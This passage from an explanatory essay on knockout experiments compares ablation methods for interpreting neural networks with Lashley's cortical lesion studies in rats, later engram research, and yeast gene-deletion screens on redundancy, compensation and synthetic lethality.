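Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on rather than removing it, so some of the games may have failed because of the false signal, even if the chip could have run them without the true one. Knockouts in neural networks have the same problem, because later layers always receive some number in place of the missing component's output.

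Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state that never arose in training.

For example, suppose a component's value is 10 + s, where s is +1 for a promising move and −1 for a poor one, and a later layer subtracts 10 to recover s. If we replace the component's value with its average, 10, the later layer gets 0, which removes the information about the move and changes nothing else. If we replace it with zero, the later layer gets −10, which is ten times the magnitude of s for any real move.

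Researchers use several kinds of replacement, each with its own risk:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | May be far outside the component's normal range |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | May be a value the component never takes |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly chosen input | Supplies specific but false information |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that lacks the relevant detail | Needs a good match, and can leak information about the original input |
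| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Preserves any signal that all the test inputs share |

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's proposal. For a component A, it uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, A = a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, M(x, A = a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. In practice, the researcher starts from the component's mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent.

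The optimal constant does the least average damage of any replacement that ignores the current input. A random replacement's damage is an average over the constants it might supply, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Zeroing a component and replacing it with the optimal constant both remove all its information about the current input, so if zeroing does more harm, the extra harm can't come from lost information. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing.

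The extra harm can be most of the damage. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

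The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which in this test used the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zeroing.

Gentler replacements, such as the mean or an optimal constant, can also hide a component's role. Suppose a network has a switch that turns planning on, and every test position requires planning. The switch has the same value each time, so both replacements leave it on, and it appears not to matter. Zeroing it might expose its role. The gentler methods measure only information that varies among the chosen inputs, so their results depend on which inputs are chosen.

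### Twelve neurons that seemed to know the capitals

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a set of neurons that passed several of the usual tests but appeared to carry no information about the question. The model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, and the task was ten two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers according to how much zeroing them reduced the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other one.

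Zeroing all 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0%. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and no pair showed an interaction above the threshold. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, zeroing the same subsets of neurons still did the most damage. Zeroing neurons chosen using the original questions also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

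Yavuz then kept the neurons active but replaced their values with those from other capital questions. The margin barely changed, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one, so there was no sign that the neurons carried even the choice between A and B.

Each neuron's activation barely changed from question to question. The typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the same neuron's average on the other questions. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a large, almost constant signal. The model needed that signal to answer confidently, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about Paris. The signal may instead set how strongly later layers respond to information from elsewhere.

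The selection method helps explain why such neurons came out on top. Yavuz screened candidates with an estimate of the effect of zeroing, which is the neuron's activation a multiplied by the rate at which the margin m changes with it:

estimated effect = a × ∂m/∂a

A large activation raises this estimate even if the activation never varies. For a swap between two questions, the estimate uses the change in activation instead of a. With the typical figures above, that change is 0.12, while a is 2.53, so the estimate is about 21 times smaller.

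The random neurons were a fair control for showing that zeroing just any 12 neurons in those layers wouldn't do the same damage. But to find out whether the selected neurons carried anything about a particular question, Yavuz needed a content-matched control, which gives the same neurons ordinary values taken from an input of the same kind with different content. Such a control can show an effect, as it did in Yavuz's second experiment, on two-step riddles, where giving some neurons values from another riddle did substantial damage.

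For a suspected planner, the matched input would be another position that also calls for planning but has a different best line. Ideally the two positions would differ by a single piece. If swapping in the component's activity from the other position changes nothing, and other components aren't making up for the swap, the component probably isn't working out the plan for the original position, since a plan has to depend on the position. If the swap ruins the choice of move, the component carries something specific to the position, but that could be the plan or just the location of the changed piece.

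## What did Lashley's search for the memory trace show?

The most famous argument that a function has no single location in the brain rests on experiments with rats. The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent more than thirty years looking for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, mainly by removing parts of rats' brains. In his 1950 summary of the work, he concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, rather than held in isolated connections there between an input and an output, as *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) recounts. He found the evidence so frustrating that he sometimes felt "learning just is not possible", a remark quoted in W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*.

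Other researchers have since repeated Lashley's maze experiments with more carefully placed lesions, and neuroscientists can now label and reactivate the cells that took part in forming a memory. Both methods provide better evidence for checking his inference.

### Rats, mazes and missing cortex

Lashley's results depended on the task from the start. In 1920 he reported that removing between 15% and 50% of a rat's cortex did not slow its learning of a motor habit, wherever the lesion was. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1926), he tested a visual habit by training rats to enter a lit compartment, where they found food, and avoid a dark one, where they got a shock. He damaged the visual cortex of some rats before this training and of others afterward.

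In a 1933 paper from the same series, *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley listed the correlations between lesion size and performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.08 for rats that learned the visual habit after the operation and 0.72 for rats that had learned it beforehand and needed retraining.

The maze experiments in Lashley's 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, became the standard example. When rats learned a maze after being lesioned, the correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for one with three and 0.30 for one with a single blind alley. When they had learned the maze before being lesioned, the correlation was 0.51 with eight blind alleys and zero with one.

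Lashley drew two principles from such results. Mass action holds that the loss of a complex ability depends on how much of the relevant area is destroyed. Equipotentiality holds that any intact part of that area can carry out the function, though perhaps less efficiently. For the maze habit, he took the relevant area to be the whole cortex. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he wrote that equal amounts of destruction produced equal losses of the habit, wherever in the cortex the damage was.

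Lashley thought functions ranged from sharply localized ones to ones, such as the maze habit, in which all parts of the cortex took part equally. In the same article he described the visual habit as a clear case of specialization, because damage to the visual cortex abolished it and damage elsewhere did not.

### How well did size predict the damage?

Lashley and Wiley tested the maze result on 127 rats with lesions covering 1.3% to 65.3% of the cortex, along with 60 intact rats. They built one large maze and closed off sections to make versions with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys. Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors. Each rat learned one version, and nearly all then learned a separate maze with eight blind alleys.

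The correlation between lesion size and errors averaged 0.72 across the four versions. For the separate maze, Lashley and Wiley fitted a curve to the average errors E of rats that had lost L percent of their cortex:

E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 × L)

By this formula, errors double with roughly every additional 10% of the cortex removed. An intact rat makes about 38 errors, a rat missing 20% makes about 155, and a rat missing 40% makes about 626. One 20% lesion would therefore add 117 errors, but two together would add 588. This large positive interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale.

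The larger sample also overturned two of Lashley's earlier findings. Rats missing less than 10% of the cortex made about one and a half times as many errors as intact rats, although he had thought that lesions smaller than about 15% had little effect on the habit of running a complex maze. He had also found that brain damage made complex mazes disproportionately harder, but this did not hold in the new mazes, which differed only in the number of similar blind alleys. Intact rats made 5.5 times as many errors in the longest maze as in the shortest, and rats with lesions made 5.6 times as many.

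Lesion size still left much of the variation in errors unexplained. Rats 117 and 118 had each lost 29.4% of their cortex, yet they made 714 and 12,844 errors in the same maze. Among the rats with lesions, errors in one maze correlated with errors in the other at 0.84 to 0.92, more strongly than lesion size correlated with errors in any maze. Intact rats showed little consistency between mazes, so something about the lesions besides their measured size was probably affecting both scores. Location was an obvious candidate, although Lashley and Wiley could usually find another rat with a nearly identical lesion and a very different record.

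To test location directly, they picked out rats whose lesions lay mostly in one area and compared their errors in the separate maze:

| Main area damaged | Rats | Average share of cortex removed | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0% | 33 |
| Hearing | 13 | 16.0% | 92 |
| Movement | 11 | 15.9% | 154 |
| Vision | 13 | 15.9% | 157 |
| Body sensation | 14 | 15.4% | 173 |

Three of the areas look equivalent, while damage to the hearing area seems to do less harm. But errors varied too much within these small groups to reliably distinguish equal effects from a nearly twofold difference. Lashley and Wiley called their evidence on exact equipotentiality inconclusive. The evidence for mass action was much stronger than the evidence that place made no difference, though people often cite the two principles together.

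### One habit or several?

Even if a lesion's location made no difference, that would not show what the cells were doing. Lashley acknowledged in 1930 that his results could mean either that the cells specialized for a habit were scattered widely and evenly through the cortex, or that there were no specialized cells. In either case, a large lesion would do more damage than a small one.

Lashley went on to argue that memory does not depend on specialized cells. Some rats first learned a habit after losing part of their cortex, and how well they remembered it depended on how much working tissue they had left. Lashley thought this could only mean that memory was a property of the total mass of tissue. But we would expect the same result if learning recruits specialized cells from whatever tissue is available, because a rat with more cortex left could recruit more or better ones.

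Lashley's knife cuts were better evidence against the idea that a habit depends on one long path across the cortex. He cut through the fibers connecting different areas of the cortex and rarely saw symptoms unless he had also destroyed a good deal of tissue. The most capable rat he had studied had cuts running the length of both hemispheres. These results don't rule out specialized cells that communicate through deeper structures or by several routes.

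The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a maze habit is not a single function. A rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell, hearing and the feel of its own movements. A larger lesion may do more harm because it removes more of these cues, even if each area of cortex has its own function.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the cortex consists of four equal zones, which handle sight, touch, hearing and the sense of body movement, and no zone can do another's work. Each cue guides a quarter of the rat's correct choices, and a zone's contribution falls in proportion to the tissue it loses. An experimenter removes 20% of the cortex in three different ways:

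| Where the 20% comes from | Damage in a maze with all four cues | Damage in a maze with only body-movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| All from the sight zone | 20% | 0% |
| All from the body-movement zone | 20% | 80% |
| 5% from each zone | 20% | 20% |

In the maze with all four cues, damage depends only on the amount of tissue removed, so the results fit mass action and equipotentiality perfectly, even though the cortex has four fully specialized parts. More lesions in the same maze would never reveal these parts, but removing three of the cues would. The example also fits the curve that Lashley and Wiley found if each piece of lost tissue multiplies the errors by the same factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount of performance.

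Lashley had a good reply to the simplest version of this objection, that the rats had lost a visual cue. Blinding trained rats did not affect the maze habit, but destroying their visual cortex abolished it, even in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze and so had never had visual cues to lose.

This shows that the visual cortex was doing something in the maze besides seeing, but not that it was doing the same thing as the rest of the cortex. It might, for example, have helped a blind rat keep track of direction. The four zones in the example need different jobs, but those jobs needn't correspond to the senses. Lashley and Wiley considered a related idea, that cortical areas might contribute to maze learning in ways other than passing on sensory signals, and that rats might differ in which areas they relied on. They thought it was possible but had no direct evidence for it.

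### Looking again at place

*Non-equipotential cortical function in maze learning* (J. M. Pickett, 1952) reports the kind of test needed in the example. When rats were limited to bodily cues, damage to different parts of the cortex no longer had equivalent effects. This supports Hunter's explanation, at least for that maze.

Lashley's own records also contained signs that place mattered. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, went back to the 1929 data on how well rats remembered the maze with eight blind alleys, known as Maze III. These rats had learned the maze, relearned it after a ten-day break, and then had surgery. Ten days later Lashley trained them again. Thomas compared their errors in the two rounds of retraining, grouping the rats by the size and place of their lesions:

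| Share of cortex removed | Place | Rats | Errors after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | Parieto-occipital | 5 | No significant change |
| 6.1–8.7% | Mostly elsewhere | 5 | Fewer |
| 9.7–11.0% | Parieto-occipital | 5 | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | Parieto-occipital | 5 | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | Parietal with frontal or temporal | 4 | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | Little or no parieto-occipital damage | 4 | No significant change |

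The parietal cortex lies toward the top and back of the brain. Among rats with lesions covering 11.6% to 14.9% of the cortex, those with parietal damage got worse and those without it did not. Lashley had noticed that some rats with large lesions and good memories had kept part of this region, but he dismissed the pattern because many rats that lost the habit had kept it too. Thomas pointed out that this doesn't follow, because damage elsewhere can also disrupt the habit, though less damage is enough in the parietal cortex.

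The groups were tiny, and with four rats only a very consistent change could reach statistical significance. Lesion size also mattered, because the smallest parieto-occipital lesions had no detectable effect. Other researchers had not studied smaller lesions because of Lashley's rule of thumb that serious loss was rare when less than 15% of the cortex was gone. A replication published in 1953 endorsed that figure, although its smallest lesion was 17.9%. Lesions that large are more likely to spread over several areas, which makes differences between the areas harder to see.

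In *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, Thomas and Weir (1975) then tested the idea on new animals. They taught 22 rats Maze III, following Lashley's procedure where he had described it, and matched the groups on their memory before surgery. Six rats lost a patch of parietal cortex, six lost cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, five lost cortex at the front tip of the brain, and five had a sham operation that left the brain intact. The parietal and inner frontal groups made significantly more errors after surgery than before, while the other two groups made slightly fewer.

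The lesions at the front tip were similar in size to the parietal ones, so the amount of tissue removed can't explain the difference. Lashley's measure of lesion size did not include the inner surface of the cortex, where damage impaired memory in this experiment. But the impairments were much smaller than those of Lashley's rats with lesions of more than 15%. Thomas and Weir showed that some places matter more than others for maze memory, but not that the memory is stored there.

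Boyd and Thomas (1977), in *Posterior association cortex lesions in rats*, later found that damage to two neighboring regions also had different effects. Parietal lesions impaired maze performance, while temporal lesions impaired a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. This double dissociation has the usual limits as evidence for separate modules, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the parts of the cortex are interchangeable for every complex task.

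An essential part of the memory system may also lie below the cortex, where lesions confined to the cortex can't reveal it. Large cortical lesions often injured the structures underneath, and Lashley and Wiley graded those injuries and found no specific effects on maze learning. But the injuries were accidental and usually came with extensive cortical damage. In *Localization of the "maze memory system" in the white rat* (1974), Robert Thompson made deliberate lesions below the cortex in rats that had already learned mazes. Lesions at only some of the sites impaired their memory.

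### Traces that later methods found

The clearest case of a localized memory trace comes from a much simpler kind of learning. If a rabbit repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the tone. McCormick and Thompson (1984), in *Cerebellum*, reported that damage to a small region of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, abolished the learned blink. The rabbit still blinked at the puff, so it had not lost the ability to blink.

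If a lesion abolishes a learned blink, the damaged region is necessary for that response, but a lesion anywhere between the memory and the eyelid could have the same effect. Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993), in *Localization of a memory trace in the mammalian brain*, used a drug to switch off brain regions temporarily while training rabbits. When they switched off the relevant part of the cerebellum, the rabbits showed no learned blinks and had to learn from the beginning once the drug wore off. When they switched off the red nucleus, which carries the cerebellum's output toward the muscles, the rabbits again showed no learned blinks, but the blinks appeared as soon as the drug wore off.

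The red nucleus was therefore needed to express the memory but not to form it. The memory had to form earlier in the pathway, and this required an active cerebellum. Permanent lesions made after training could not have distinguished the roles of the two regions, since a lesion to either one would have abolished the learned blink.

For other memories, researchers have found specialized cells mixed in with ordinary neighbors. Han, Kushner and colleagues (2009), in *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, studied the amygdala, a region involved in learned fear. They raised the level of the protein CREB in a small share of its neurons, which made those neurons more likely to help store a new memory. After mice learned to fear a sound, the researchers killed the neurons with extra CREB, and the mice lost much of that fear. Killing a similar number of neurons chosen without regard to the memory had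 no such effect.

Lashley's method could hardly have found a memory carried by a particular minority of cells. Cutting out a block of tissue removes memory cells together with all their neighbors, and another block a few millimeters away may contain just as many memory cells. Removing either block may therefore have a similar effect, which looks like equipotentiality.

Researchers can also test cells by switching them on. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, labeled neurons in the hippocampus that were active while a mouse learned to fear a particular box. Later they put the mouse in a different box and used light to activate the labeled neurons. The mouse froze, as it would have in the box it had learned to fear. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, review many such experiments and use the term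 "engram cells" for cells that learning activates and changes, and whose later reactivation leads to recall.

A memory may extend beyond the region where such cells are found. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions*, examined 247 regions in mice that had learned to fear a place. They identified 117 regions that probably held engram cells, based on which neurons were active during learning and recall. They then artificially activated the cells in some of these regions, and recall was stronger when they activated several groups together than when they activated one. The full count of 117 is less certain than the results for the regions they tested this way.

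The cells involved may not all be neurons. Williamson, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-associated astrocyte ensembles regulate memory recall*, found that reactivating certain astrocytes, a type of support cell, could also trigger recall in mice. An experimenter who considered only neurons as components would have missed them.

### Which conclusions survive?

Lashley was right that a complex memory need not sit in one spot. The fear memory that Roy and colleagues mapped is one example, although some memories, such as the learned blink, are localized. His finding that larger cortical lesions do more harm to maze learning has also held up on average, though results vary widely between rats.

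The evidence for equipotentiality across the whole cortex is weaker. Even for Maze III, supposedly Lashley's strongest case, the parietal and inner frontal areas matter more than the front tip. Equipotentiality could still hold approximately within a smaller area such as the parietal cortex, since none of these experiments compared all of its parts with one another.

Lashley's claim that memory belongs to the total mass of tissue rather than to individual cells is the hardest to defend. Mice can lose a fear memory when a small, selected group of neurons dies, yet keep it when a similar number of other neurons die. This result is closer to a possibility Lashley raised in 1930 and then argued against, that specialized cells are scattered through the tissue. However, nobody has shown the same for the memory of Lashley's mazes, and a learned fear may be stored differently.

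Unlike artificial networks, Lashley's rats also had days to recover and were then retrained, so their remaining tissue could change before he finished measuring the damage. A network with frozen weights can't relearn during a knockout. But Hunter's objection applies to it equally, because specialized parts can look interchangeable when a test can be solved in several ways. In both brains and networks, whether a function looks localized also depends on the unit examined. The fear memory is distributed across brain regions, but a selected minority of the cells within them may carry much of it.

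## Why do many gene knockouts have no visible effect?

Yeast geneticists can delete exactly one gene, whereas Lashley could not cut out one kind of cell without also removing its neighbors. Most of the time, the yeast cells keep growing normally after the deletion. Some of the deleted genes have functions that the cells didn't need under the conditions of the experiment. In other cases the cell compensates for the loss, which it can do in several ways. Normal growth after these deletions therefore doesn't mean that most genes do nothing.

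### How many genes can yeast do without?

In *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002) deleted 5,916 baker's yeast genes (about 96% of those known at the time), one per strain. They replaced each gene with a marker carrying its own DNA "bar codes", so they could grow thousands of strains together in one flask and track each strain by how common its bar codes were.

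In a rich medium containing glucose, 1,105 of the genes (18.7%) were essential, and the cells could live without any one of the others. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly, at 12% to 90% of the normal rate. Losing any one of the remaining genes, roughly 69% of the total, had no visible effect on growth.

Some knockouts have no visible effect in rich medium because the medium supplies what the cell can no longer make. A cell that can't make the amino acid lysine, for example, can absorb it from its surroundings. When Giaever and colleagues used a medium without lysine, every gene known to help make it proved necessary, as did one that probably carries out a missing step in the process.

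*The chemical genomic portrait of yeast* (2008) extended this approach to 1,144 tests with chemicals and other stresses. It found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one test. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 18.7% because the latter counts only deletions that kill the cell. The difference comes partly from the added conditions and partly from the more sensitive standard.

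A knockout's effect can go unnoticed because the test isn't sensitive enough. *A comprehensive strategy enabling high resolution functional analysis of the yeast genome* describes a growth competition precise enough to show that most yeast genes contribute to growth. Competition magnifies small differences in growth rate. A strain that grows 1% slower completes 99 doublings while its rivals complete 100, so its population halves relative to theirs.

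Testing many conditions also makes false positives more likely. Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, combined 14,495 screens of yeast knockouts and found that virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one. "Strong" here means more than three standard deviations from the typical mutant. If the results were pure noise following a bell curve, 0.27% of them would be that extreme, so a gene tested in 8,000 screens would appear to have a strong effect in about 22 of them.

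How often a gene has a strong effect is therefore more informative than whether it ever has one. The median gene had a strong effect in 0.6% of screens, about twice the rate noise would produce, and the highest rate was about 31%. The lowest tenth of genes had rates below 0.3%, and we can't distinguish them from genes that do nothing using this count alone.

Measuring a gene's activity can't replace knocking it out either. Giaever and colleagues found that, of the genes yeast makes more active when growing on the sugar galactose, fewer than 7% were needed for the best growth. In concentrated salt, the share was below 1%.

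### Spare copies

Genomes pick up extra copies of genes by accident, and a copy that still does the original job can cover for the loss of the original. Giaever and colleagues found that 8.5% of the non-essential genes had a close relative elsewhere in the yeast genome, compared with 1% of the essential ones. By those figures, deletion killed the cell for under 3% of the genes with a relative and about 20% of the genes without one. In *Generating robustness*, Weitzman describes a 2003 study in which Zhenglong Gu and colleagues analyzed growth measurements for nearly all the single deletions and also concluded that duplication protects against the loss of a gene.

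These comparisons don't prove that duplicate copies protect against gene loss, since less important genes might be more likely to survive as duplicates. A more direct test is to remove both copies. Two yeast genes encode Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins function. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) deleted one of these genes and used a weakened version of the other. The resulting strain had abnormal interactions with genes involved in many different cellular processes.

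Spare copies can't explain most null results, because more than 90% of the non-essential genes had no close relative by this count. The number of genes with close relatives is somewhat undercounted, though, because some of the genes most likely to have a working backup were never tested. Giaever's team dropped 96 genes from their list because the sequences were too similar to others to target separately, and the collection lacks three genes for the main pumps that remove sodium from the cell for the same reason.

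Duplicates also aren't always interchangeable. Yeast has two related genes, *GPD1* and *GPD2*, for a step in making glycerol, which protects cells from drying out in concentrated solutions. Deleting *GPD1* slowed growth in concentrated sorbitol, but deleting *GPD2* did not.

### Rerouting without a spare

A cell can also compensate for a lost gene by sending more material or signals along a different route. In a 2005 article, the biologist Andreas Wagner called this distributed robustness and contrasted it with redundancy.

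Suppose a cell needs 10 units of a chemical per minute. It makes 6 through one pathway and 4 through another, and either pathway could supply all 10. If a gene deletion blocks the first pathway, the second speeds up and growth doesn't change. The second pathway contains no copy of the deleted gene, so comparing DNA sequences would not reveal the backup.

Yeast similarly has two ways to obtain the amino acid tryptophan. It can make tryptophan, using enzymes encoded by genes such as *ARO1*, or import it through transporter proteins. Costanzo and colleagues found that losing *ARO1* together with either of the transporter genes *BAP2* and *TAT1* did much more harm than expected from the separate losses. Enzymes and transporters are very different proteins, but both help supply the cell with tryptophan.

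A change of conditions can have the same effect as a second deletion. Cold and high pressure reduce the amount of the cell's main tryptophan transporter, and Turco and colleagues report that strains unable to make tryptophan cannot grow in either condition. These strains were also unusually sensitive to 1,138 chemical compounds, which suggests that many of them interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan.

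Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, tried to measure the potential for rerouting from a wiring diagram alone. Their method removes as many connections as possible while preserving every influence, positive or negative, that one element has on another:

redundancy = 1 − (connections that must stay ÷ all connections)

Suppose gene B represses gene A directly and also activates gene C, which represses A. The direct connection adds no new influence, so it can be removed, and the redundancy is 1/3 because it is one of three connections.

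A network diagram can show alternative routes that would never work in practice. Albert and colleagues traced most of the redundancy in the metabolic network of the worm *C. elegans* to "currency metabolites", molecules such as ATP that take part in many reactions. Two reactions that both use ATP are connected in the diagram, but one usually can't substitute for the other.

Rerouting can also make a part's contribution to a function in the intact network differ from the effect of removing that part. These two quantities are easy to confuse, and Ay and Krakauer distinguished them in 2006. In the two-pathway example, the larger pathway supplies 60% of the chemical, but removing it has no effect on growth.

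### Different parts with overlapping jobs

Biologists use the term degeneracy when structurally different parts, like the enzyme and the transporter, can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew attention to it in 2001. The term overlaps heavily with distributed robustness, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) lists the two as alternative names for one idea. Still, degeneracy describes the parts, whereas distributed robustness describes how the whole system responds to a loss.

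James Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) describes degenerate parts as both functionally redundant and functionally independent. Because they share one function but differ in others, deleting one may be harmless in one condition and harmful in another, whereas two identical copies should compensate for each other's loss in every condition.

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had proposed measures of redundancy and degeneracy in 1999. Their method adds random noise to some of a system's parts and checks how much of it reaches the output O. The amount is the mutual information MI, in bits, which is how much the output reveals about the state of the noisy parts. For a system of n parts,

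R = (sum of MI for each part alone) − MI for all parts together

D = Σ from k = 1 to n of [average MI for k parts − (k/n) × MI for all parts together]

Redundancy R is high if the parts' separate effects add up to more than their combined effect, because they affect the output in the same way. Degeneracy D measures how much of the total information groups of every size account for, compared with a share proportional to their size. Half of the parts would account for half the information if the parts acted independently, so if they account for more, the parts' effects overlap.

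Light switches make this easier to follow. Suppose a system has four switches, the lights are the output, and flipping switches at random is the noise. The middle columns list the average number of bits that the lights reveal when 1, 2, 3 or 4 switches flip at random:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch controls its own light | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four control the same light | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
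| Two lights: two switches control the left, one the right, one both | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |

Redundancy is highest when all four switches do exactly the same thing, while degeneracy is highest in the last system, where the switches overlap but some have different effects.

Neither measure predicts whether a knockout will be null. Suppose two genes are normally on, and a cell grows if at least one of them is on. Noise in one gene never affects growth while the other stays on, so MI is 0 for each gene alone. Switching the two genes on and off independently at random stops growth a quarter of the time, so the pair's MI is about 0.81 bits. R is then −0.81 and D is −0.41, even though each gene is a perfect backup for the other. Kocaoglu and Alexander found negative values in some individual runs of their simulated gene networks and said their biological meaning was unclear. Backups of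 this kind may be one cause of those values.

The measures are also impractical for large systems. A system of 100 parts has more than 10^30 subsets, and Kocaoglu and Alexander conclude that calculating degeneracy this way is infeasible for even moderately sized networks. Albert and colleagues add that the redundancy formula gives one number for the whole system and doesn't show which parts are redundant.

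Degeneracy is a more useful explanation. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses it to explain brain lesions that do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. But nobody has established how much of the robustness in living things comes from degeneracy.

### When the mutation triggers its own repair

Some organisms respond to a mutation by increasing the activity of related genes. The evidence began with a puzzle in zebrafish, where researchers can take away a gene's product by mutating the gene or by blocking its messenger RNA (mRNA), the working copy from which the cell makes protein. The second method, called a knockdown, uses an injected short synthetic strand called a morpholino.

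Rossi and colleagues compared the two methods in 2015 on *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure* (2020) recounts that the mutants had no obvious defects, whereas the knockdowns had severely malformed vessels. The emilins, a related group of genes, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdowns. Another team found the same pattern for a muscle gene, *actc1b*. A related gene was more active in mutant embryos, which had only mild muscle defects, but not in knockdowns, which had severe defects.

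The trigger appears to be the damaged mRNA. Cells break down mRNA that contains a premature stop signal, and this breakdown somehow increases the activity of genes with similar sequences. The 2017 review *Genetic compensation* describes two mutations in the same part of one zebrafish gene. The mutation with the milder effect caused more of the mRNA to break down, and interfering with the breakdown made the effect more severe.

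*Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) reports a further test, on the zebrafish gene *appb*. Mutations that introduced a premature stop codon raised the activity of two related genes. This response required the breakdown of the mRNA and did not depend on the amount of Appb protein, so the cells were reacting to the faulty mRNA rather than to the loss of the gene's function. The response also occurred in human cells early in their development into neurons, but it was undetectable at a later stage and in the adult zebrafish brain.

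Some mild mutants do not compensate in this way. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* (2022) studied zebrafish with *chsy1* mutations. The fish grew into healthy, fertile adults, although earlier knockdowns of the gene had caused severe defects. None of the related genes measured was more active than usual. The morpholino used in the knockdowns may instead have caused the defects by affecting other genes, a known problem with the method.

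Injecting the morpholino into the mutants can separate these explanations. The mutants already lack the working gene, so if the morpholino harms them as badly as it harms normal fish, it must be acting on something else. If the mutants resist it, the morpholino probably harms normal fish by blocking the intended gene, and something in the mutants makes up for the gene's loss.

The mRNA mechanism probably explains few of the null results in the yeast collection, because Giaever's team removed almost the whole coding sequence of each gene, leaving no damaged mRNA to break down. Yeast can still compensate by another slow route, in which cells with a mutation elsewhere that offsets the missing gene take over as the strain multiplies. Turco and colleagues estimate that such mutations raise the relative risk of assigning a gene the wrong function by no more than 3%.

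In both cases, a permanent deletion gives the organism longer to adjust. *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* (2020) found compensation in a stable line descended from edited fish, and argues for examining the edited fish themselves. Comparing generations can reveal a defect that later compensation hides, but it does not by itself identify the mechanism.

### Deleting genes two at a time

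Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell survives the loss of either one but dies when it loses both. Synthetic lethality is the most extreme form of negative interaction, in which losing both genes does more damage than expected from the effects of losing each one alone.

Costanzo and colleagues used automated breeding to make about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 yeast genes. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones, in which the double mutant grew better than expected. The average gene had negative interactions with only about 2% of the genes tested. Essential genes, which the researchers weakened because they could not delete them, had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

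A list of a gene's interactions can show which other genes it works with, even if deleting it alone is harmless. Suppose a cell can survive using either of two pathways, and each pathway needs all three of its genes. Deleting any one gene leaves the other pathway working, so all six single knockouts are harmless. Of the 15 possible double knockouts, the 9 that remove one gene from each pathway are lethal, and the 6 that remove two genes from the same pathway are harmless.

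The three P genes therefore share one set of lethal partners, and the three Q genes share another. A researcher who knew nothing about the pathways could sort the genes into the right groups by comparing their lethal partners. Genes in the same group need not interact with each other.

Costanzo's team did this with real genes by correlating their full interaction profiles, which were based on only one trait, how well the yeast grew. Genes with correlations above 0.4 formed small clusters that often matched known protein complexes or pathways. At lower correlations, these clusters merged into larger groups for processes such as DNA repair, and then into groups for compartments such as the nucleus.

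The profiles also led to a new module of six poorly understood genes. These genes had very similar interactions, including strong negative ones with *ARO1*, so Costanzo and colleagues suspected that they help deliver amino acid transporters to their proper place. When they tested this, they found that the transporter Bap2 was in the wrong place in mutants lacking one of the genes, and that mutants in the pathway took up less of the amino acid phenylalanine. Earlier work had shown that all six genes matter in cold and under high pressure, and the interactions linked that finding to a specific function.

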